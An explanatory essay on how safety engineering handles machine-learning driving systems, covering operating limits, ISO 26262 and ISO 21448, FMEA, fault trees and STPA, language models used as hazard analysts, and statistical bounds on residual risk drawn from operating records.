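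Nancy Leveson, who studies software accidents, goes further than Smith. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Lutz's study supports a weaker version of this claim. It found that safety-related errors tended to originate in the requirements, while other errors more often came from the design.

If the specification may be wrong, some protection has to come from outside the program, as it did in 1960 when a group of people did not believe the radar. NASA requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one software error and to let people override the automation.

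### What learning adds

A hand-written program may have a specification that does not fit the world, while a trained network has no complete specification. Engineers choose the network's training data, its structure and a loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. The choice of loss function can cause problems, because a standard one does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Two networks can also have the same overall score but fail on completely different scenes.

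Nobody can inspect a neural network line by line. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators could identify the number that overflowed, the missing code and why someone had left it out. A large network has millions or billions of parameters, few of which a person can interpret. Engineers can still test the network, but they usually cannot trace a wrong answer to a particular mistake.

A network can also be very confident when it is wrong. Many networks that sort objects into classes calculate a raw score for each class and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

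confidence in a class = e^(score for that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a kangaroo gets scores of 6, 2 and 0. The network's confidence that the kangaroo is a pedestrian is then 403.4 ÷ (403.4 + 7.4 + 1), or about 98%. The percentages always add up to 100%, so none is left over for "something else". Engineers can adjust the scores so that the confidence matches how often the network is right, but *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* warns that this adjustment becomes less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. Familiar inputs can cause errors too. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network detected a person.

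Retraining can also have side effects, because the same parameters affect many behaviours. For example, training a network to resist deliberately misleading images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Changes to conventional software have side effects too, but engineers can often see which other parts of the program use the code they changed.

### Koopman and the "Vee"

Engineers often develop safety-critical systems in stages drawn as a V. Going down the left side, they write requirements, divide the system into parts and design each part in detail. They write the code at the bottom. Going up the right side, they test each part against its design, then the assembled parts against the plan for combining them, and finally the whole system against its requirements.

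At a US Department of Transportation workshop in 2024, Koopman said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". A network has no detailed design that explains what each of its parameters should do, so the lowest-level tests have nothing to check against. This matters in Nolte and colleagues' probabilistic account because a careful design process gives engineers good reason to believe that a system is safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief.

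Suppose a safe system always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. If the design work justified 90% confidence that the system is safe, a pass raises this to about 97%. If engineers begin at 50%, a pass raises their confidence only to 77%, and they need three independent tests of the same strength to reach 97%. More testing cannot always make up the difference. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

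Nolte and colleagues reply that open environments, as well as machine learning, break this process, because they reduce the confidence that engineers can have before testing, whatever kind of software they use. They propose analysing the environment carefully, writing down every assumption about it and continuing to check those assumptions after release.

This reply is correct but does not refute Koopman. An open environment weakens the top of the V, where engineers write the requirements and test the finished system against them, while machine learning weakens the bottom, where they would otherwise check a detailed design. A learned driving system has both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Nolte and colleagues accept that AI components have risks of their own, and they call traditional engineering rigour necessary but not sufficient for safety.

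### What learning gains

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns* calls it a virtue that neural networks need no explicit specification, because this suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is one such problem. Engineers can write a rule for how a car should treat pedestrians, but they cannot list every arrangement of pixels that shows one.

Learning can also produce graded responses to cases that no rule covers. A traffic light with a fixed threshold for metal either detects a bicycle or does not. A camera system trained on many vehicles may recognise a cargo bike that was not in its training data, because the bike resembles other bicycles. On a damp road like the one in Koopman's plot, a learned planner may slow down a little, even if its engineers wrote rules only for wet and dry. Hand-written code can respond gradually too, but someone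 has to know in advance which quantity matters and how to measure it.

### A sorting test for investigators

To classify a failure, an investigator can imagine a hand-written program that receives the same sensor readings as the car and follows the written requirements exactly, then ask whether it would have failed too. For many perception tasks, nobody could actually write such a program. The investigator should use the requirements as they stood before the failure, because hindsight makes it easy to read a missing rule into vague wording.

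1. If the imaginary program would also have failed, check the sensor readings. If they did not contain the necessary information, the car needs better sensors, more cautious behaviour or narrower operating limits. If they did, the engineers need to change the requirements.
2. If the requirements do not settle what the program would have done, treat this as a gap in the specification. Two competent programmers could have made different choices.
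3. If the program would have succeeded, replay the recording to find the component that went wrong first. A learned system also contains hand-written code, so the cause may be an ordinary bug. If it was a network, the remedy is better data, different training or a safeguard around the network.

Suppose a car drives over a fire hose and damages it. The network detected the hose and measured its height correctly, but the requirements allowed the car to drive over anything lower than 10 centimetres. A program that followed those requirements without fault would have done the same. The engineers need to add a rule about fire hoses, and probably about emergency scenes in general, then relabel the training data to match. Retraining on the old labels could make the car drive over hoses even more consistently.

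In another case, a car fails to brake for someone crossing the road with a cello case on their back. The requirements said to stop for every pedestrian on a crossing, and the cameras and lidar recorded the person clearly, but the network classified them as a road sign. A faultless program would have stopped. The engineers need more training examples of people carrying large objects. A rule about cello cases would not help, because the network would still classify the person as a road sign. Until the retrained network is ready, the engineers could make the car brake for any solid object that lidar detects in its path.

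The last case involves both problems. A new kind of electric scooter goes on sale after a car's release. The requirements list five classes of road user, and the car must slow down for anything that fits none of them. The network classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian with 99% confidence, so the car predicts walking speed and turns across the rider's path. The new vehicle came from the open environment, but the faultless program would have slowed down, so by the test this is a machine-learning failure. Adding a class for scooters would fix this case, but the next new vehicle could cause the same failure. The engineers therefore also need more reliable confidence scores or a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

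## Setting operating limits and analysing hazards

Engineers derive most requirements for a safety-critical system by deciding where and when it may operate, then searching for what could go wrong there. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, contrasts this with common practice in machine learning, where developers gather as much data as they can, often collected for another purpose. Nothing guarantees that this data covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

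### Writing an operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of a small robotaxi service might contain these entries:

- streets inside a mapped area, with speed limits up to 35 mph
- any time of day, but only streets with lighting after dark
- dry weather or light rain
- no snow, ice or standing water
- no roadworks that close a lane

Each restriction gives up some trips in return for fewer surprises, and some are much more worthwhile than others. Suppose the service makes 1,000 trips a day and has ten surprises, and that 100 of the trips and three of the surprises happen in rain. If the cars stop working in rain, the rate falls from 1 surprise per 100 trips to 7 in 900, or about 0.78 per 100. Now suppose that 300 trips and three surprises happen at night. Stopping at night leaves 7 surprises in 700 trips, so the rate stays at 1 per 100. A restriction lowers the average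 risk per trip only if the excluded condition accounts for a larger share of surprises than of trips, or if its surprises are worse than average.

Waymo made a large trade of this kind in November 2026. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company suspended freeway driving nationwide after California regulators banned its cars from the state's freeways. The fleet returned to driving mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

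The environment inside an ODD is still open. If 20 yes-or-no conditions describe a scene and the ODD fixes five of them, the other 15 can still combine in 32,768 ways. An ODD also can't restrict conditions that nobody has thought of. The list above has no entry for parades, loose horses or burst water mains, so any of them can occur within the ODD.

A restriction is also useless unless the system can detect when it applies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that older safety practice often left this to a person, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits. A "no ice" restriction requires a way to measure how slippery the road is, or a cautious substitute such as not driving below 3°C, which would cancel many trips on roads with no ice.

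Even a condition that the car can detect may appear too late to avoid. A car that must avoid roadworks may first see them after turning a corner, and a car limited to light rain will sometimes be on the road when a downpour starts. Koopman and Widen therefore want a car to have an acceptably safe response when something suddenly forces it out of its ODD. Designers must plan for another such exit each time they add a limit to the ODD.

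A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat the conditions as met when they aren't. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as qualifying, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. The paper recommends biasing the system towards staying off and checking the conditions with more than one kind of sensor.

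Setting one limit for all kinds of driving can also be misleading. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added artificial noise to the camera images in 1,996 driving clips and measured how much worse a driving model's planned paths became. They allowed the average error to rise by up to 15%. Across all clips, the model stayed within that allowance up to a noise level of 50. For clips involving stop signals, it did so up to 70, the highest level tested. For clips that involved moving slightly to the right within tight margins, the limit was 30, although that figure comes from just seven clips.

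Stop signals had a looser noise limit than lane keeping, but their failures were more often severe. When noise or another disturbance changed the model's explanation of what it was doing, 11.8% of cases at stop signals fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Severity here means how far the planned path moved, so it is only a proxy for harm. Still, an ODD with a single limit for camera noise would hide both differences.

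### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

With the ODD written, engineers can start a hazard analysis and risk assessment. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers take a malfunction, such as unintended acceleration, and combine it with a driving situation, such as waiting at a crossing. They rate each combination on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
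- **Exposure** runs from E1 (the driving situation is very improbable) to E4 (it is highly probable).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D brings the strictest development requirements. Low-risk combinations get the label QM, for "quality management", which means that the standard asks for no special safety measures. When every rating is at least 1, the table gives the same result as adding the three numbers:

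S + E + C: 6 or less = QM, 7 = A, 8 = B, 9 = C, 10 = D

Suppose a steering system can pull a car gently towards oncoming traffic on a busy road. A crash could kill (S3) and the situation is common (E4), but an alert driver can easily hold the wheel (C1). The three ratings add up to 8, so the hazard gets level B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, the sum rises to 10, and the same hazard gets level D.

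Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to push some systems to higher levels for this reason. Rating every hazard C3 is the natural cautious choice for a driverless car, but then controllability no longer helps engineers tell hazards apart. A backup computer that stops the car doesn't lower the rating either, because controllability concerns what people can do. The backup is part of the design and needs its own safety requirements.

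Koopman and Widen describe two further limits of the standard. It ties hazards to malfunctions, so it implicitly treats a system that works exactly as designed as safe. It also has engineers treat hazards one at a time and doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks, though many small risks can together exceed the total that society accepts. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up.

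A QM label can therefore give false reassurance. Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation of the hands-off system QM because the driver remained responsible for the car. A separate analysis of insufficient performance in the same system found that, even with no broken part, a wrong judgement about the road could cause severe injuries that drivers would not always manage to avoid.

### Failure modes and fault trees

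Engineers have two long-established ways of connecting hazards to their causes. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up through the system. One row of an FMEA table might record that a camera's lens heater fails, the lens fogs up, and the car detects pedestrians late.

Many versions of FMEA also give each failure a priority number. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) calculated it by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability. This makes a long table easy to sort, but it can be misleading. If detectability is 3 in both cases, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens scores 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, and so does a very frequent failure with no impact.

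To build a fault tree, analysts start from one bad outcome and work down through its causes, connecting them with "and" and "or", until they reach basic events. They then look for the smallest combinations of these events that produce the outcome. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*).

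Suppose a car cannot brake if its brake computer fails, or if both of its hydraulic circuits fail. The computer fails once in a million trips and each circuit once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the brakes on a trip is

1/1,000,000 + (1/10,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1.01 in a million

Almost all the risk comes from the computer, so adding a third circuit would reduce it very little. Multiplying the circuits' failure probabilities is valid only if the circuits fail independently. Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same software, so their failures were not independent.

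Both methods work well for parts that break, but many robotaxi accidents can happen without a broken part. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into the bus. In another case, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath.

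An analyst could add "tracker ignores the back half of a bus" to an FMEA table, but would have to think of that failure first, and a list of components does little to suggest it.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. An accident can happen because a command was wrong for the situation, even though every component worked as designed. The analysis goes as follows:

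1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths and injuries.
2. List the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
4. Examine every command for ways in which it could be unsafe.
5. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might have no effect.

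A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed; gives it when doing so creates a hazard; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied this method to an AI system and found several unsafe versions of a typical command. It says analysts should ignore existing protective measures at this stage, so that they don't dismiss an unsafe command too early.

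In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) breaks an unsafe control action into a source, a type, a command and a context. For example, a computer provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The context matters because few commands are always dangerous. Pulling over is usually cautious for a robotaxi, but it was disastrous when one did so with a person under the car.

Waymo has used STPA alongside the older methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components. An STPA analysis can become large. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle at the car-parts maker Continental.

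Some steps of the method are more systematic than others. Thomas notes a complaint that the step for unsafe control actions works well but the search for loss scenarios feels ad hoc, and proposes a formal structure for the scenarios too. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that how analysts draw the control structure also depends on their perspective. If they leave out the police officers who direct traffic, even careful work in the later steps will not cover the officers' commands.

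### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. The standard calls this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Such a shortcoming causes hazardous behaviour only in certain circumstances, called triggering conditions. For example, low sun can be a triggering condition for a camera that performs poorly in glare.

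The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, as in many tests | Low sun hides a traffic light, as engineers have found |
| **Unknown** | Someone carries a disco ball, and the car would avoid them | A new kind of scooter appears, and the car would misjudge its speed |

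The aim is to make both the known and unknown hazardous areas small enough, and the unknown one is harder to reduce. Analysis, testing and driving turn unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers can then redesign the system so that a known scenario is no longer hazardous, or change the ODD to exclude it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this as a repeated process, in which engineers may have to revisit their list of hazards each time they find a new triggering condition. The standard also requires monitoring after release.

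Engineers cannot directly observe how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates scene layouts, runs navigation software through them in a simulator, and flags layouts where the software breaks a safety limit. Each discovery reveals one scenario, but thousands more may remain if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail.

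According to Koopman and Widen, the standard presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. Whether it is complete enough depends on the combined risk of what they have missed. Analysis alone can't measure that risk, but operating records can at least put a bound on it.

### A road worker with a stop/slow paddle

Koopman's example of a fixed stop sign and a hand-held one shows how STPA and ISO 21448 work together. Suppose roadworks have closed one of two lanes, and a worker at each end holds a paddle with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. They let traffic through from one direction at a time. A robotaxi that treats the paddle as an ordinary stop sign will stop, detect a gap and drive into the single lane while the worker is still holding traffic back.

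The losses are injuries to workers or road users, and delays to emergency vehicles. One hazard is that the car is in the single lane when oncoming traffic has been told to use it. Another is that the car stops and blocks the road. In the control structure, the worker directs the car with the paddle, the driving software controls the brakes and motor, and the sensors supply feedback. The worker also watches whether the car responds as directed.

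The command to examine is "drive through the single lane". Three of the four kinds of unsafe control action give useful results:

| Unsafe control action | Possible triggering conditions | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives the command while the worker shows STOP | The pole rests on the ground, the worker wears ordinary clothes, or a bend hides the roadworks | If a person could be holding the sign, stay stopped until SLOW appears or the sign proves to be fixed |
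| The software does not give the command after the worker shows SLOW | Glare hides the word, or the worker's other hand seems to signal "stop" | If the wait exceeds a set time, ask a remote assistant |
| The software stops driving before the car has left the single lane | The worker at the far end turns SLOW towards oncoming traffic, so the STOP face points at the robotaxi | Obey only the paddle that controls the car's own direction, and clear the lane unless something blocks it |

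The fourth kind, wrong timing, leads to a requirement that engineers can express as a distance. Suppose the worker turns the paddle to STOP as the car approaches. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs

speed × 0.5 + speed² ÷ (2 × 3)

metres to stop, with speed in metres per second. This comes to about 26 metres at 25 mph and 49 metres at 35 mph. If the network can read a paddle reliably only from 40 metres, engineers need to improve it or make the car slow down near roadworks.

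Loss scenarios then separate the possible causes. The network may have mistaken the paddle for a fixed sign, which is a performance insufficiency. Or it may have recognised the paddle, but the requirements had only one rule for all stop signs, which is a specification insufficiency.

The requirements also need checking against each other. Staying stopped is right at a paddle, but at a newly installed fixed sign it could leave the car waiting for a pedestrian who is leaning on the pole, so the long wait ends with a request for help and not with a decision to go. Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. If the first requirement were carelessly written, the car would wait for the student to show a SLOW sign, which would never happen.

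Traffic manuals are a good source of further triggering conditions. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) tells workers who direct traffic at an unlit spot in a night-time emergency to hold a flashlight in the left hand and the paddle or flag in the right. To stop traffic, they wave the light slowly in a low arc. Limiting the ODD to lit streets makes such encounters rarer, but a power cut can cause both the darkness and the emergency.

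Some people who direct traffic have no paddle. *Part 6D Flagger Control* generally forbids workers to use hand movements alone to control a single lane that carries traffic in both directions, but it makes exceptions for uniformed police and for emergency responders at an incident. Requirements that mention only paddles would miss both groups.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with situations like these. Futurism describes a video in which one stopped and did not turn left while a construction worker made hand signals and pointed a stop sign at it. The cause is unclear, but the mixed signals match the triggering conditions for failing to proceed. Hogan reports that Waymo's November 2026 recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

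### What the methods find

Few studies have compared these methods directly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA, applying each method to a different system. The systems controlled train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings.

| Method | Average share of reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
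|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, even per minute of work, though by that measure it led FMEA by only about 10%. The percentages in the first column are shares of the requirements that the students reported, so they do not show how much each method missed. They add up to 100%, which suggests that the study counted duplicates separately, since it seems unlikely that no two methods ever produced the same requirement. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might get different results.

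Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system, which warns drivers and brakes if they do not respond. They report 13 hazards that both methods found, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software errors, contrary to the view that it is useful only for hardware. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found was classed as an interaction between components.

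These results are better evidence for using both methods than for replacing one with the other. Either analysis alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards, and nobody knows how many other hazards both missed.

### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis is slow, and much of it is working through checklists, so engineers have begun to use language models for it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at exploring each way a command could be unsafe, with practitioners reviewing the results. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language models against real analyses built by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy.

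Rating the hazards is harder for the models. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial ISO 26262 analyses, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. It held back 1,000 for testing and compared nine models' answers with those of certified safety engineers. The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for assigning the ASIL, the standard's risk rating, was only 0.261 when every level was given equal weight in the average.

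Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but plausibility may be too lenient a test. No model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' chain of events from situation to hazard. The models often left out critical details of the situation and were particularly poor at judging controllability.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made their ratings more dangerous. Among cases that experts had placed at levels A to C, the share that the models labelled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, so more real hazards would have escaped special safety measures. The models tested included GPT-5.5. Stronger ones have since appeared and may do better.

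In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how thorough the models are. They built an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

The tool prevents a model from skipping a slot, but the model proposes the controllers and commands. If the model leaves the road worker out of the control structure, the tool creates no slots for the worker, and the table still looks complete. Language models therefore seem most useful for extending a list of possibilities. Engineers still need to check the control structure and make the ratings themselves.

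### Judging an analysis that cannot be complete

A long list of hazards may still have large gaps, and so may a list with every box filled in. One way to estimate the gaps is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and see how much their lists overlap. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = team 1's hazards × team 2's hazards ÷ hazards on both lists

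If team 2 found half of the hazards team 1 found, it probably found about half of all hazards, so the total should be about twice the number team 2 found.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried this on two companies competing for a British defence contract. Halfway through the assessment phase, the companies had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of about 84, but the companies had found only 64 between them. By the end, they had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then about 47, of which they had found 46.

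Part of this large apparent improvement was probably real, but different auditors matched the lists on the two occasions, and the companies had dropped some optional features in between. The simplest omissions are perhaps more instructive. One company listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each team then lists 50 hazards, about 41 of which are on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of about 61. Together the teams have found about 59, so they would believe they had nearly all of them when about 41 were still missing. In an open environment, many of the hard ones will be unusual combinations that neither team thought of.

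The result also depends on how matching hazards are identified and counted. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards, so there are 13 shared hazards when counted from the FMEA list and 11 when counted from the STPA list. The estimated number of hazards that both methods missed is about 6 with the first count and 10 with the second. With language models, the effect can be much larger. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists by similarity of meaning instead of shared words, the measured agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

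It therefore helps to fix the matching rules in advance and have someone outside both teams apply them. The teams should differ in method and background, and they should not see each other's lists until both have finished. Two runs of the same language model are a poor substitute for two teams because both runs are likely to miss the same things.

Teams that identify the same hazard can still disagree about how severe it is. Caseley and colleagues found that the two companies' severity ratings matched for 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, the ratings were at opposite ends of the scale, with one company choosing negligible and the other catastrophic. Some differences had good explanations, such as a design that used more toxic materials, but nobody would have noticed the differences in a project that relied on one team's ratings.

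The hardest test of a hazard analysis comes after release, when events reveal the hazards it missed. Caseley and colleagues describe a measure proposed by the safety researcher Suokas, the share of hazards in accident reports that the analysis had already identified. Suokas measured 71% for one common technique, in which a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from its intended behaviour.

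A robotaxi developer could apply this to triggering conditions as well as hazards. Suppose that, of 40 field events, 36 involved a listed hazard, but only 24 also involved a listed triggering condition. The analysis would score 90% for hazards and 60% for triggering conditions. The score for triggering conditions is more informative, because a vague hazard such as "the car hits something" covers every collision but doesn't help prevent any. To avoid hindsight, the developer should compare each event with the list as it stood beforehand.

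Outsiders can rarely do this check, because companies seldom publish their hazard lists. After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones, the company said the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both, as quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. This explanation does not show whether Waymo's analysts had foreseen either problem.

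Developers should also count near misses, because waiting for accidents to reveal the gaps would be slow and harmful. Dietterich warns that a car may not detect all of them. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and someone keeps that distance only by jumping out of the way. The car's log will show no violation. To find the near miss, the developer has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

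## Bounding the remaining risk from operating records

Operating records can bound the risk from hazards that an analysis missed, because they include injuries whether or not any analyst foresaw the cause. This bound also covers kinds of surprise that nobody has seen yet, as long as future driving resembles past driving.

### The failure-free bound

The simplest record to interpret is one with no failures. Suppose a car fails at an unknown but constant rate, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of covering a given distance without a failure is then

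e^(−rate × distance)

A car with a high rate is unlikely to get far without failing, so a long clean record is evidence against high rates. To reject a rate with 95% confidence, the car must go far enough that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving for distance, or for any other measure of exposure, gives

exposure needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ rate

The exposure needed is about 3 ÷ rate at 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. It is 0.7 ÷ rate at 50% confidence and 4.6 ÷ rate at 99%.

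Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. One violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two to about 63,000.

Statisticians call the resulting limit on the rate a confidence bound. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit over many uses. The chance that this particular car's rate is below the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low and high rates were before the test.

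### Test driving before release

Two researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, applied this formula to road deaths in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need a record without a single death over

3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

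A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the rate takes much longer than bounding it. The chance variation in a count of events is roughly the square root of the count, so a 95% margin of 20% requires

(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, proving that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles. Injury rates are easier to bound because injuries are more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate at the human level.

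Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before release. That still seems right, but a commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster than the hypothetical 100-car fleet they considered. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, about nine times as many as that fleet would have covered. Developers can now gather the evidence within a couple of years, but only because the public is already sharing the road with the cars.

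### Flight software and the limits of debugging

Aviation demands far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time between failures is about 10^10 hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, or about 114,000 years with ten copies, which is closer to what a project could afford.

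Reliability-growth models can be used to try to save testing time. Testers fix each bug they find, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay fairly close to a straight line.

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. According to the fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight while the failure rate falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

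Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. As with Koopman's heavy tail, the later repairs removed faults that rarely caused failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except by another long run without failures.

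### How far a clean record predicts

A developer with a clean record usually wants to know how long it will last. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which begin with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. For an observer who begins with no view about the rate, the answer is

chance of no failure over the next stretch = past exposure ÷ (past exposure + next stretch)

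The chance is one half if the next stretch is as long as the past record, and 1 in 11, or about 9%, if it is ten times as long.

This is consistent with a 95% bound. After 275 million miles without a death, a rate of 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles is plausible and well below the bound, yet a fleet with that rate would have about an even chance of a death in the next 275 million miles. A fleet that doubles its mileage every year drives more miles each year than in all previous years combined, so a record without deaths is weak evidence that the next year will pass without one.

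Other evidence can improve the prediction, such as a simple design, a proof that part of the software meets its specification, or the developer's record with similar products. But this evidence has to be almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

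A good development record does not justify such a strong belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* earlier projects, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) by their formula. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers could honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, and a curve chosen for mathematical convenience may add optimism that nobody intended. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. An assessor states an engineering goal for the failure rate, ε, and a prior confidence, θ, that the car meets it. The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and reports the least favourable result. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is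 no higher than some limit *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In this worst case, a good car only just meets its goal and a bad car only just exceeds the limit, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart by driving.

In the paper's example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough:

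0.9 × 0.992 ÷ (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.471) ≈ 0.95

With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement is 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million lies between them.

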